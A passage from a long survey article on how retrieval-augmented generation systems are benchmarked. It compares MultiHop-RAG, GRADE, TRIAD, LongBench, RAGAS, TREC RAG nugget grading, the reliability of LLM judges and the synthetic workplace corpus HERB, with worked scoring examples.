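The corpus is also small. Its 609 articles average 2,046.5 tokens each, or about 1.25 million in total, and some models can now process about that much at once without a retriever. The articles are all the same kind of record, linked by a shared name or topic. The corpus has nothing like the chat message about Dana's ticket, or an incident recorded in several kinds of document.

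The benchmark is still useful. Short answers are easy to score without an LLM judge, so two laboratories can score the same output and get the same number. The labeled evidence lets researchers separate retrieval failures from reasoning failures, which is how they found the odd result for inference questions. When the benchmark was released, its articles were also newer than the training data of some widely used models, an advantage over Wikipedia questions that has since faded. MultiHop-RAG is a reasonable first test of whether a system can gather several pieces of text, but a high score is weak evidence that the system can work out which pieces to look for.

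### Chains of questions and newer generators

Lee and colleagues argue that MultiHop-RAG counts pieces of evidence as hops, when it should count the steps of reasoning that depend on each other. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026) distinguishes between parallel and sequential retrieval. In parallel retrieval, the question already contains every name the system needs, so all the searches can run at once. In sequential retrieval, the first result supplies the name for the second search, as when someone asks for the capital of the country where a certain person was born.

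The Federal Reserve question is parallel, and the question about the cleaning contract is sequential. MultiHop-RAG's method tends to produce parallel questions because GPT-4 is given all the claims at once and must use each one. Even the inference questions, which hide the name of the bridge entity, describe that entity separately for each article.

MuSiQue's chains are a better test of sequential search, and agents do well on them. *SAG2* (2026) reports a Recall@10 of 86.6% on MuSiQue for a single run of its retriever and 95.4% when a language model can call the retriever repeatedly. The model averaged 2.34 calls per question on MuSiQue and fewer on HotpotQA. FRAMES (Krishna et al., 2024) also compares systems that search once with those that search in several steps, and evaluates retrieval and reasoning together. It draws on Wikipedia, so the concern about memorized text applies to it too.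 Researchers still use HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FRAMES. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026), for example, tests its agent on all three, among others.

GRADE returns to news but builds real chains. Lee and colleagues took articles from July 2024 to April 2025 and had a language model turn factual sentences into triples of subject, relation and object. Triples that share an entity join up into paths of two to five steps, and each path becomes a question whose answer is the last entity. The number of steps measures how hard the reasoning is. For retrieval, they define the difficulty of a question q with needed chunks c₁ to cₙ as

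D(q) = 1 − (the lowest similarity between q and any of c₁ … cₙ)

If the memo has a similarity of 0.8 to the cleaning question and the Ortiz contract 0.4, the difficulty is 0.6. The measure uses the lowest similarity because missing one chunk is enough to prevent the system from connecting the evidence.

Errors were more common on questions that took more steps and on those with harder retrieval. On sports questions, average accuracy fell from 68% at two steps to 48% at five. For OpenAI's o1-mini, an older reasoning model, the error rate was 24% on two-step questions with the easiest retrieval and 57% on five-step questions with the hardest. A single average would hide these differences. A company could group its own test questions by number of steps and retrieval difficulty to see whether its system fails at searching or at reasoning.

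GRADE also has questions that require matching different names for the same thing, such as "bird flu (H5N1)" and "H5N1 virus". In the health articles, 51% of the two-step questions and 74% of the five-step ones required such a match. This is closer to how company records refer to each other, though names with a shared meaning are still much easier to match than "Dana's ticket" is to the right ticket.

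TRIAD is meant to generate questions from a company's own documents. It picks a chunk, retrieves similar ones from the existing vector index, and asks a language model for a topic that connects them and then for a question. A second model rejects the question if it is unclear or if any single chunk is enough to answer it, and sends it back with comments. Brehme and Jatowt ran TRIAD on the documents behind HotpotQA and MuSiQue and kept 481 and 478 questions out of 600 each. In samples of 100, human checkers found that 91% and 85% needed several chunks, so the second model had failed to reject the rest.

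Since both kinds of question draw on the same documents, one can check whether the generated ones are a good substitute. These are the results for MuSiQue, with five retrieved chunks and the same language model throughout:

| Embedding model | Recall, MuSiQue's questions | Recall, TRIAD's questions | Answer correctness, MuSiQue's | Answer correctness, TRIAD's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.105 | 0.247 | 0.200 | 0.242 |
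| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.541 | 0.931 | 0.269 | 0.449 |
| Google Embedding-001 | 0.629 | 0.946 | 0.299 | 0.459 |
| Google Embedding-002 | 0.772 | 0.967 | 0.323 | 0.440 |

The retrievers rank in the same order by recall on both question sets, which supports Brehme and Jatowt's claim that generated questions can be used to compare systems. But TRIAD's questions are far easier to retrieve for. They come from chunks that a vector search had already found to be similar, and bge-small, the model behind that search, nearly catches up with Google's models on them. The order by answer correctness differs, with Embedding-002 first on MuSiQue's questions and third on TRIAD's. A company that generates questions this way could safely rule out the weakest retriever, but it would need harder questions to choose among the other three.

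## LongBench: questions about long texts supplied in full

Some models now have a context window (the amount of text a model can accept at once) large enough to hold a corpus the size of MultiHop-RAG's. If all of a company's files fit in the window, the company could in principle skip retrieval and give the model everything along with each question. LongBench tests models under that condition by supplying a long text and a task based on it. The score measures how well a model reads, because the model never has to find the right document in a large collection. This is close to the oracle setting, except that the evidence comes with all the text around it.

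### Version 1: 21 tasks, most of them from older datasets

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *LongBench*, put together 4,750 items in English and Chinese. The English texts average 6,711 words and the Chinese ones 13,386 characters. That was long for 2023, when many models could accept only a few thousand tokens. The items cover 21 tasks in six categories:

| Category | Items | What the model has to do |
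|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 750 | Answer from a story, research paper, legal document or report |
| Questions on several documents | 800 | Combine facts from Wikipedia articles or Chinese web pages |
| Summarization | 800 | Summarize government reports, meetings or sets of news articles |
| Learning from examples | 800 | Continue a pattern after seeing up to 600 worked examples |
| Synthetic tasks | 600 | Count the different passages in a shuffled pile, or match a summary to one of 30 passages |
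| Code completion | 1,000 | Write the next line of a program |

Only five of the tasks were new; six came directly from earlier datasets, and ten were adapted from them. For the English questions that span several documents, taken from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and the similar 2WikiMultihopQA, LongBench used the full Wikipedia articles that contain the evidence. It added articles with distracting passages until the text reached a maximum length, then shuffled all the articles.

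Models could answer some of the questions about Wikipedia articles from memory. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 31.7 on HotpotQA without seeing any text and 51.6 with it. Llama-2-7B scored 25.5 without the text and 25.4 with it, so reading the articles didn't help. On the English part of MultiFieldQA, which three PhD students wrote for the benchmark, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 15.7 without the text and 52.3 with it.

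LongBench scores all answers automatically. It uses token F1 for most questions, accuracy for classification and synthetic tasks, and edit similarity for code, which is higher the fewer characters one would have to change to reach the correct line. For summaries it uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that the summary and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The length of that series divided by the length of the summary is precision, and divided by the length of the reference it is recall. The two combine as in F1. If the reference is "the committee approved the budget", the summary "the committee rejected the budget" shares four of five words in order and scores 0.8. Bai and colleagues warn that these metrics may underrate models that write longer answers.

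The overall score weights each category equally, so the synthetic tasks count for a sixth of it. ChatGLM2-6B-32k scored 41.4 overall and Llama-2-7B scored 26.8. Half of that gap comes from the synthetic tasks, on which they scored 47.7 and 4.1. A company should look at the question-answering categories separately.

The overall results also can't show how much length lowers a model's score, because the tasks differ in length. The stories average 18,409 words, and one of the code tasks averages 1,235. LongBench-E, a companion set, corrects for this by taking 13 of the English tasks and using a similar number of items from each of three length ranges: under 4,000 words, 4,000 to 8,000, and above 8,000. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score was 17% lower on the longest texts than on the shortest, while ChatGLM2-6B-32k's was only 4% lower.

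Running all 4,750 LongBench items can take 15 to 30 hours on eight consumer graphics cards. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 237 items in *MiniLongBench*. They fitted a statistical model to the results of 20 language models, grouped items that behaved alike, and kept one item per group. The smaller set requires 4.5% of the original computation, and its rankings of more than 60 models correlated at about 0.97 with those from the full set. Several tasks have only four to six items left, so the smaller set can rank models overall but can't reliably show what kind of text a model handles badly.

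### Version 2: longer texts and harder questions

By the end of 2024, models could easily answer questions whose answers appear directly in the text. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a new set of 503 four-option multiple-choice questions. The texts run from 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000 and an average of 104,000. Multiple choice removes the problems with F1 and ROUGE-L, but random guessing scores 25%.

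The team wrote and filtered the questions as follows:

1. Ninety-seven annotators, all with or studying for a degree, uploaded documents that they had read or used themselves. The system rejected anything shorter than 8,192 words.
2. For each text, the annotator wrote a question, four options, the answer and the supporting evidence. The instructions ruled out simple lookups, counting large numbers, trick questions and questions that need a lot of outside knowledge.
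3. GPT-4o mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash tried to answer. If all three were right, the annotator had to make the question harder.
4. One of 24 expert reviewers tried to answer, using search tools within the file. A correct answer in under three minutes also sent the question back. After 15 minutes the reviewer could give up.

Annotators earned 100 yuan for each accepted question, plus up to 50 for a longer text and 50 for a harder question. The researchers then checked 70 questions themselves. They found 68 fully correct and couldn't find the answers to 67 with 15 minutes of web searching.

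The human score of 53.7% also comes from the reviewers' answers. They had 15 minutes for texts that can take hours to read, and the filter had removed the questions they solved fastest, so a model that scores above 53.7% has only outperformed educated people working under time pressure.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

At release, OpenAI's o1-preview led with 57.7%. GPT-4o scored highest among models that answered without reasoning first, with 50.1%. It scored 33.1% when given the questions without the texts, so memory and clues in the options helped a little, but far less than on HotpotQA.

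The official LongBench v2 leaderboard has no models newer than July 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leads it with 63.3%. Later scores come from model developers. The Hugging Face page for Alibaba's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* gives 68.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 64.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 63.2% for Qwen3.5 and 54.5% for GPT-5.2. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SKT, gives scores between 61.4% and 64.6% for four open-weight models, with Qwen3.5 at 64.6%.

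The best of these scores is only about ten points above o1-preview's, though models improved enormously on other tests over the same period. Flawed questions probably explain few of the remaining wrong answers, since the researchers' own check suggests that only about 3% of the questions are flawed.

With 503 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so differences of a few points between models mean little. SKT found that 87 of the questions contain Chinese characters, although the benchmark is supposed to be entirely in English. Removing those questions raised A.X K2 from third place to second among the four models. SKT had an interest in that result, but it published both sets of results.

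Length still reduces accuracy in newer models. On RULER, a set of synthetic tasks of adjustable length, A.X K2 scored 97.5 at 4,000 tokens, 92.7 at 128,000 and 86.6 at 256,000, twice the length it was trained on. Task difficulty matters too. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 tokens and more. The leading models did well on several of the basic tasks, but every model's scores collapsed as the tasks became harder.

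### Retrieved passages compared with the full text

Both LongBench papers also tested whether a model does better with the full text or with passages retrieved from it. In the 2023 experiment, Bai and colleagues cut each text into chunks of 200 or 500 words (characters in Chinese) and gave the model the best seven short chunks or the best three long ones. The model therefore received about 1,400 or 1,500 words, compared with an average of 9,151 in the full HotpotQA texts. The retrievers were OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, an open dense model called Contriever, and BM25. These are the average scores on the eight question-answering tasks, with seven short chunks in the retrieval runs:

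| Model | Context window (tokens) | Full text | OpenAI embeddings | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 16,000 | 40.7 | 39.9 | 30.3 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 32,000 | 36.1 | 34.4 | 25.7 |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 4,000 | 19.9 | 24.0 | 17.5 |

Retrieval helped only Llama 2, the model with the smallest context window. When a text was too long for a model, the researchers cut out the middle, so Llama 2 often didn't see the evidence in the full-text run. Retrieval let it see passages that would otherwise have been cut. It still scored well below the other two models, and the paper concludes that retrieval can partly make up for a model's weakness with long texts but can't replace the ability to handle them.

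GPT-3.5-Turbo scored nearly the same overall with and without retrieval, but the effect of retrieval varied widely by task. Retrieval raised its score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 37.7 to 44.9 and on MuSiQue from 26.9 to 30.4, but lowered it on HotpotQA from 51.6 to 46.6. Retrieval removes distracting articles, which would help, but it sometimes removes evidence too. With the OpenAI embeddings, all three models scored higher with seven short chunks than with three long ones, perhaps because seven chunks can come from more places in the text.

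In the 2024 experiment, Bai and colleagues retrieved much more text. They cut the version 2 texts into chunks of 512 tokens, ranked the chunks with an embedding model, and supplied the top 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 in their original order, which came to between about 2,000 and 131,000 tokens. They compared the results with a run in which the model received the text itself, up to 128,000 tokens.

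Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus did not improve significantly with more than about 32,000 tokens of retrieved text. At that amount, both scored higher than they did with the full text, Qwen2.5 by 4.1 points. GPT-4o could evidently use a long input, since it kept improving up to the largest amount, where it came within 0.6 points (about three questions) of its full-text score.

The paper also takes these results to confirm that retrieval alone can't solve the questions. But they are weak evidence about retrieval, because the texts are short relative to the amount retrieved. At a typical four tokens for every three words, the median text has about 72,000 tokens, or 140 chunks. The top 64 chunks are almost half of such a text, and the top 256 are all of it. So for more than half of the questions, GPT-4o's best retrieval run gave it the whole text in the original order.

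The search was also easier than a real one because the query contained the four answer options as well as the question, so it always included the wording of the correct answer. An employee asking when the cleaning contract ends wouldn't list possible dates in the query.

These models are old, and some newer ones seem to need less help with texts of this size. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) compared direct reading with "harnesses", programs that have a model work through a text in several calls. On 50 of the longer LongBench v2 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 60% and 68% in all five configurations, a difference of four questions. On OOLONG-Synth, another long-text test, it scored 64% by direct reading and 70% to 86% with the harnesses. The best way to process a text therefore depends on the task, even when the text fits in the context window.

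### When retrieval is still needed

Retrieval is unavoidable when the files don't fit in the model's context window. Qwen3.5 accepts 262,144 tokens, enough for about 128 articles of the length found in MultiHop-RAG. An extended mode accepts about 1.01 million tokens, enough for about 490 articles. For BrowseComp-Plus, even the first 512 tokens of every document would total 51 million tokens, which would fill the extended window about 50 times for every question.

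Retrieval can also save money when the files fit in the model's context window. One configuration in LongHarness Bench cost 19 cents per LongBench v2 question. At that price, 10,000 questions a month would cost a company $1,900, and texts several times as long would normally cost more. Storing the processed text can lower the cost if many questions use the same files, but it saves less when the files change every day.

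A company can also use retrieval to find the right documents and then have the model read them in full, which helped GPT-4.1 on BrowseComp-Plus. LongBench scores can help a company choose the model for that second step, since a model that reads poorly will waste good search results. They don't measure how often the search will find the right documents.

### Dialogue, code and company files

A few LongBench tasks use material like a company's. Version 1 has 200 items based on meeting transcripts, including product meetings, in which the model must summarize what was said about a given topic. Version 2 has questions about dialogue histories, code repositories and tables. SKT's results by category show how newer models do on them, and the human column comes from the original reviewers (all figures are percentages):

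| Category | Questions | Humans | Qwen3.5 | GLM-5.1 | A.X K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 175 | 55 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 60.6 |
| Several documents | 125 | 36 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 53.6 |
| Learning from the text | 81 | 63 | 75.3 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 70.4 |
| Dialogue history | 39 | 79 | 76.9 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 79.5 |
| Code repository | 50 | 44 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
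| Tables and other structured data | 33 | 73 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 42.4 | 63.6 |

The best model appears to depend on the kind of text. Nemotron has the lowest overall score of the four models but the highest scores on dialogue and structured data. It leads on dialogue by only one question, which could easily be chance. On structured data, it answered 21 of 33 questions correctly and A.X K2 answered 14, a larger difference but still from a small sample. A company that works mainly with spreadsheets has some reason to ignore the overall ranking.

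The dialogues also differ from workplace chat. Twenty of the questions concern exchanges between AI agents, and 19 concern a user's conversations with an AI assistant. None involves several colleagues talking in one channel. *LongSocialBench* (2026) comes closer, because it gives models whole online discussion threads. Six leading closed models averaged between 46% and 60% when answering directly, and between 54% and 67% when reasoning step by step. These scores can't be compared directly with the dialogue scores in the table because the questions are different, but they suggest that long conversations between people are still hard for models to follow.

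LongBench's questions about code repositories come closest to testing cross-system references, because a question can depend on several files that refer to each other. But programs usually refer to other files by exact name, and every file is in the text. The chat message about Dana's ticket doesn't give the ticket's exact name, and the ticket isn't supplied with it.

LongBench also leaves out several problems that come before reading. It doesn't test choosing which of a company's systems to search. It also doesn't test permissions, although two employees may have access to different files and so need different inputs for the same question. The texts are fixed, and the benchmark doesn't label facts that a later document has replaced. If a question about the meal allowance came with only the old policy page, $50 would be the correct option.

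Every question in version 2 also has one correct option, so a model never gains by saying that the evidence is missing. SKT built a test of Korean manufacturing knowledge that does reward abstaining, with 670 answerable questions and 166 unanswerable ones. All six models tested did worse at recognizing unanswerable questions than at answering the others. GLM-5.1 had an F1 of 77.4 on the answerable questions and 51.7 on abstaining.

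The same test shows how much models rely on the text they receive. When SKT's *A.X K2 Technical Report* added a document that misstated the answer, A.X K2's overall score fell from 69.0 to 41.4 and Qwen3.5's from 67.4 to 7.8. All six models lost at least 15 points. Supplying every file means including any outdated policy page, though the page should do less harm if the newer e-mail is also in the input.

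For a small collection, however, a LongBench-style test may be right. A firm with 60 contracts of 3,000 words each has about 240,000 tokens of text, which just fits in Qwen3.5's normal window. If the firm supplies all of it along with the memo about Ortiz, the system can't miss either document that the cleaning question needs. The same applies to the three records that explain the $200 credit. Larger companies can do this for a single project or customer, and HERB includes a comparable test on workplace records. Context windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to about a million since 2023, so more collections will fit. Such a firm would learn more from questions about its own contracts, with the full text supplied, than from any retrieval leaderboard. The questions should include some whose answers have changed and some that the contracts can't answer.

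## RAGAS and the TREC RAG track: grading free-text answers

MultiHop-RAG and LongBench v2 can mark an answer right or wrong because each question has a short answer or one correct option. Many questions at work need longer answers. If an account manager asks why a customer received a $200 credit, a good reply needs a few sentences about the outage and how it affected the customer. A reply might explain the outage correctly but leave out the customer's complaint and give the wrong date. A right-or-wrong grade would either treat that reply the same as one that is entirely made up or hide the wrong date.

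The usual solution is to break the text into small claims and grade those. RAGAS checks whether the retrieved text supports each claim in the answer. The TREC RAG track, run by NIST, checks the answer against a list of facts that a good answer should contain.

### RAGAS: checking the answer against the retrieved text

RAGAS is a set of scoring methods that a company can apply to its own system without writing reference answers. It does not include a corpus or questions. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) defines three scores, all of which rely on a language model (GPT-3.5 in the paper's tests).

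The best known is faithfulness, their name for groundedness, which means that the retrieved text supports the answer. The model splits the answer into short statements, then decides for each one whether it follows from the retrieved text:

Faithfulness = (supported statements) / (all statements in the answer)

Suppose an employee asks what she can claim for meals on a trip in August. The retriever returns the travel policy page but misses the July e-mail that raised the allowance. The system answers: "You can claim up to $50 a day. Keep the receipt for any meal over $25. Submit your claim within 30 days. Alcohol isn't covered." The policy page supports the first three statements and doesn't mention alcohol, so faithfulness is 3/4 = 0.75.

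To score answer relevance, the model reads only the answer and writes several questions that the answer could fit. The score is the average similarity between the embeddings of these questions and the embedding of the real question. If three generated questions have similarities of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84, the score is 0.88. The metric is meant to penalize incomplete or padded answers. By design, it does not measure whether the answer is true. Changing $50 to $500 in an answer would probably produce much the same questions.

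Context relevance is the share of retrieved sentences that the model picks as needed for the answer. If the policy page has 20 sentences and the model picks three, the score is 0.15. A low score indicates irrelevant text in the search results, but the metric can't show that the e-mail is missing.

Es and colleagues tested the RAGAS scores on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, people chose the better of two answers or two sets of retrieved text. The scores matched their choices 95% of the time for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. When GPT-3.5 simply rated faithfulness from 0 to 10, its ratings matched people's choices 72% of the time, so splitting the answer into statements helped. But the faithfulness test was easy because ChatGPT had written one of the two answers without seeing the page, so the 95% is weak evidence that the method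 would catch one wrong figure in an otherwise sound answer.

### Nuggets: checking for the facts an answer needs

Faithfulness also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. An answer that said only "Keep the receipt for any meal over $25" would score a perfect 1. The TREC RAG track deals with this by grading answers against nuggets, which are single facts that a good answer should contain. TREC first used nuggets in 2003, when the whole process was manual.

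The RAG track began in 2024 with 301 questions from Bing's search logs and a corpus of 113 million web passages. Teams submitted answers of up to 400 words, with citations for each sentence. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how GPT-4o can do the grading:

1. A language model or a NIST assessor identifies the documents that are at least related to the question.
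2. GPT-4o goes through these documents and builds a list of up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The 20 most important nuggets stay on the list.
4. GPT-4o compares each answer with the list and decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The wording doesn't have to match.

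NIST's assessors also did this work by hand for some questions. They took about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets from scratch, and about one hour to edit a draft by GPT-4o.

One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. These are five of its nuggets, with GPT-4o's grades for one answer:

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Yes |
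| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Their involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Yes |
| Their trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | Partly |

The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. Partial support counts as zero, so the score on these five nuggets alone would be 2/4 = 0.5.

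The track grades citations separately. A grader compares each sentence with the first passage it cites and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Sentences without a citation also count as 0. The average over all sentences, called weighted recall, is another measure of groundedness.

A system can do well on one of these scores and badly on the other. The 2025 results in Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, include these four systems, all graded by people:

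| System | Vital nuggets covered | Citation support (weighted recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.84 |

Of the 20 systems whose nuggets people graded, the one with the best-supported sentences covered the fewest vital facts. A company choosing by groundedness alone would have picked that system.

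### How well automatic grades match human ones

The organizers measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders is (1 − tau)/2.

In 2024, Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic grading with grading by people who used edited nuggets. Ranking systems by their average score over 36 questions gave a tau of 0.887, so the two methods ordered about 6% of system pairs differently. Ranking them on one question at a time gave an average tau of only 0.490, or about 25% of pairs. When people had also written the nuggets from scratch, tau for whole systems was lower, at 0.727, partly because this comparison had only 20 questions.

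Averaging over many questions cancels out many of the errors in single grades, so automatic nugget grading can help a company choose between two systems. It is a poor way to find individual bad answers, and Pradeep and colleagues call it inadequate for debugging them. When humans edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only matched them to the answers, the single-question tau rose to 0.662.

The 2025 results show the same pattern. In the published nugget scores for those 20 systems, human and fully automatic grading gave opposite orders for only 15 of the 190 pairs. Single labels were much less reliable. When language models graded documents for relevance on a five-point scale, the best run matched the human assessor's grade only 34% of the time.

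Automatic scores can also be far too high or too low even when they rank systems roughly correctly. For one 2025 system, human assessors scored citation support at 0.41, while GPT-OSS 120B scored it at 0.68. A company would need to check a sample by hand before taking a groundedness score of 0.9 from an LLM judge to mean that 90% of its system's statements have support.

*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports official results for the team's seven systems in that year's track. A much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did the matching. On the same 25 questions, the median system in the track covered 48.8% of the vital nuggets people had written but only 15.5% of the automatic ones. The team's stronger systems still scored above its weaker ones on both lists. Longer answers tended to score higher, especially with the automatic nuggets (an average correlation of 0.72),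 and the score does not penalize excess length.

People reading whole answers don't always prefer the one with more nuggets. On 17 other questions, the team's system built on GPT-5.6 Sol covered more vital facts than its one built on the open-weight model GLM-5 (0.892 to 0.853), but NIST's assessors preferred the GLM-5 answers on 13 of them. Those answers were shorter and easier to read, though the team couldn't show that this was the reason. On the 25 questions where assessors listed the important facts before comparing answers, they favored the GPT-5.6 Sol system, but that difference could be chance.

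When a language model picks the better of two answers, the result can depend heavily on which model is the judge. In the team's own tests on 20 questions, one of its systems beat the organizers' baseline 17.5% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, 25% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 45% with GPT-5.6 Luna, though the answers were identical each time. EnterpriseRAG-Bench, a set of half a million simulated company documents, uses three judges when it corrects its labels.

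### Can a system be tuned to its judge?

A more serious objection is that developers can build a system to score well with the model that grades it. The dispute began with relevance labels, which determine the retrieval scores. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with those from UMBRELA, an automatic relevance judge, on 77 submissions to the 2024 track. The two sets of labels ranked the systems so similarly that the paper concluded UMBRELA could replace people for ranking whole systems.

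Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, citing a counterexample. A team from Clarke's university had deliberately submitted a run that used GPT-4o's relevance judgments to order its results. The run came 5th under automatic grading and 28th under human grading.

They then simulated every team doing something similar by reordering all the submitted results with UMBRELA's own labels. Among the top 60 systems, tau between human and automatic rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning the two rankings put more pairs of systems in opposite order than in the same order. Twelve systems had nDCG scores above 0.95 with automatic labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

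Nuggets have the same weakness. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, built a system that generates its own nuggets and writes its reports around them. In a deliberate worst case, they gave it the real nuggets and the judge's instructions, and its automatic scores rose to nearly perfect. But a system can also guess some of the real nuggets, particularly if a similar language model wrote them, so scores can be inflated without any leak or cheating.

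Judges may also favor systems like themselves. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested judges made from rerankers and found that each rated its own reranker highest, followed by others from the same model family. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), LLM judges rated every LLM-based ranker above reference rankings that were better according to human labels.

Defenders of LLM judges reply that human grades are unreliable too. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, found that GPT-4o and NIST's assessors gave the same citation grade 56% of the time. They had another person regrade 537 of the disagreements without help from a model. This person agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor only about a third of the time. Some assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. This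 is good evidence that a disagreement isn't always the model's mistake, but it depends on one extra person's grades and doesn't address tuning.

Another reply is that a higher score from a similar model may be deserved. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) points out that a judge may favor its own model's answer because the answer is better or clearer. Clarke and Dietz's simulation partly supports this, since reordering results with UMBRELA also improved them according to human labels. But the automatic scores exaggerated the improvement and scrambled the order of the best systems.

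The objection therefore matters most for small differences between strong systems. Even without the simulated tuning, tau was only 0.51 among the top 20 systems in 2024. Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping the nuggets and the judge's instructions hidden from developers. A company can do this with its own test by hiding some questions from its engineers and having people grade those answers.

### Grounded answers can still be out of date

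Even a perfect judge of groundedness would check only whether the retrieved text supports the answer. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that an answer can be faithful to incorrect retrieved text. In a company, the incorrect text is often a policy that has since been replaced.

The correct meal allowance for August is $65, but the retriever found only the old page. These are the faithfulness scores for three possible answers:

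| Answer | Faithfulness | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| $50 a day, receipts, 30 days, no alcohol | 3/4 = 0.75 | Wrong |
| $50 a day, receipts, 30 days | 3/3 = 1.00 | Wrong |
| $65 a day, receipts, 30 days | 2/3 = 0.67 | Right |

The only answer with the right amount scores lowest. That is reasonable for catching unsupported statements, since the system had no evidence for $65. But a company that used faithfulness to measure accuracy would prefer the answer that costs the employee $15 a day. Citation grading has the same limit, because Thakur and colleagues treat the cited passages as the "ground truth".

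The gap between groundedness and correctness also appears in real systems. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that uses a small Llama model to answer students' questions about policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave its answers an average of 1.63 for groundedness but only 1.24 for correctness. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, gave averages of 1.67 and 1.44. It came close to the human average on groundedness but scored correctness too high, and its correctness scores for individual answers agreed only slightly with the human ones (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Outdated text is only one possible cause of such a gap. LayerRAG-Bench measures groundedness failures more directly.

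Nuggets can catch an outdated answer only if the list includes the current fact. If GPT-4o built the list from both the policy page and the e-mail, it might include both amounts, because its instructions don't mention dates. An answer of $50 would earn credit for one of them. A person could instead write a single vital nugget, "the allowance for August is $65", and the $50 answer would fail it. But the person would have to know that the e-mail exists and that it overrides the page.

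## HERB and WinSyn: questions whose evidence is spread across workplace records

HERB and WinSyn both use a synthetic corpus, a document collection that a program or language model writes to resemble a real one. Because the benchmark designers create the records, they can be sure of finding every e-mail that overrides a policy page, which nobody can be in a real company with tens of thousands of records. HERB spreads the evidence for its questions over chat, meetings, documents and code, so it tests cross-system references directly. WinSyn has only e-mail, but its questions cover months of a project and often need long answers.

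### How HERB makes its questions and records

Choubey and colleagues at Salesforce released HERB in June 2025. It simulates a software firm with 530 employees, 30 products and 120 customers. Of its 39,190 artifacts, 33,632 are Slack messages. The others include 3,562 pull requests (proposed code changes), 400 documents, 321 meeting transcripts and a record for each employee and customer.

To avoid artificial questions like those they saw in MultiHop-RAG, the team started with the questions:

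1. Experts wrote 41 question templates and listed the reasoning steps each one needs. One template asks which company has the most unresolved bugs in a given product.
2. They designed nine workflows that would produce the evidence, three each for planning, developing and supporting a product. In one, engineers merge a change and later reverse it for security or other reasons.
3. GPT-4o wrote the messages, transcripts and documents for each workflow, and the pipeline recorded which artifacts support which question.
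4. The pipeline worked out each answer from those artifacts in small fixed steps, because a language model that answers a multi-hop question in one go is unreliable.

One question asks for the employee IDs of the author and all reviewers of a product's requirements document. A product manager drafts the document and shares it in Slack, where a colleague comments. The manager revises it and presents it at a meeting, where two more people suggest changes. The transcript identifies them only by name, so the system must look up their IDs in the employee directory. Finding all four IDs therefore requires the document, the Slack messages, the meeting transcript and the directory. A system that reads only the document will find the author and miss the three reviewers, for an F1 of 0.4.

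Several things make this harder. During the review, another employee asks for comments on a different document, and the people who comment on that one don't count. Employees can share a name, and one sample transcript lists two Alice Taylors and two Fiona Martinezes among its 17 attendees. Products also have more than one name. In a sample message, the Slack channel is named after SecurityForce, but the document shared there has "rityAIX" in its title.

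HERB has 815 answerable questions, of which 260 ask for people, 238 for content such as product feedback, 187 for links or pull requests and 130 for customers. GPT-4o grades the content answers from 1 to 100. For the other types, it extracts the IDs, links or company names from the answer, and F1 measures how well they match the reference. The overall score is the average of the four types' scores. HERB also has 699 unanswerable questions, which use the same templates but ask about things the records don't contain, such as demos of competing products when the team never discussed any.

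### Where systems lose points

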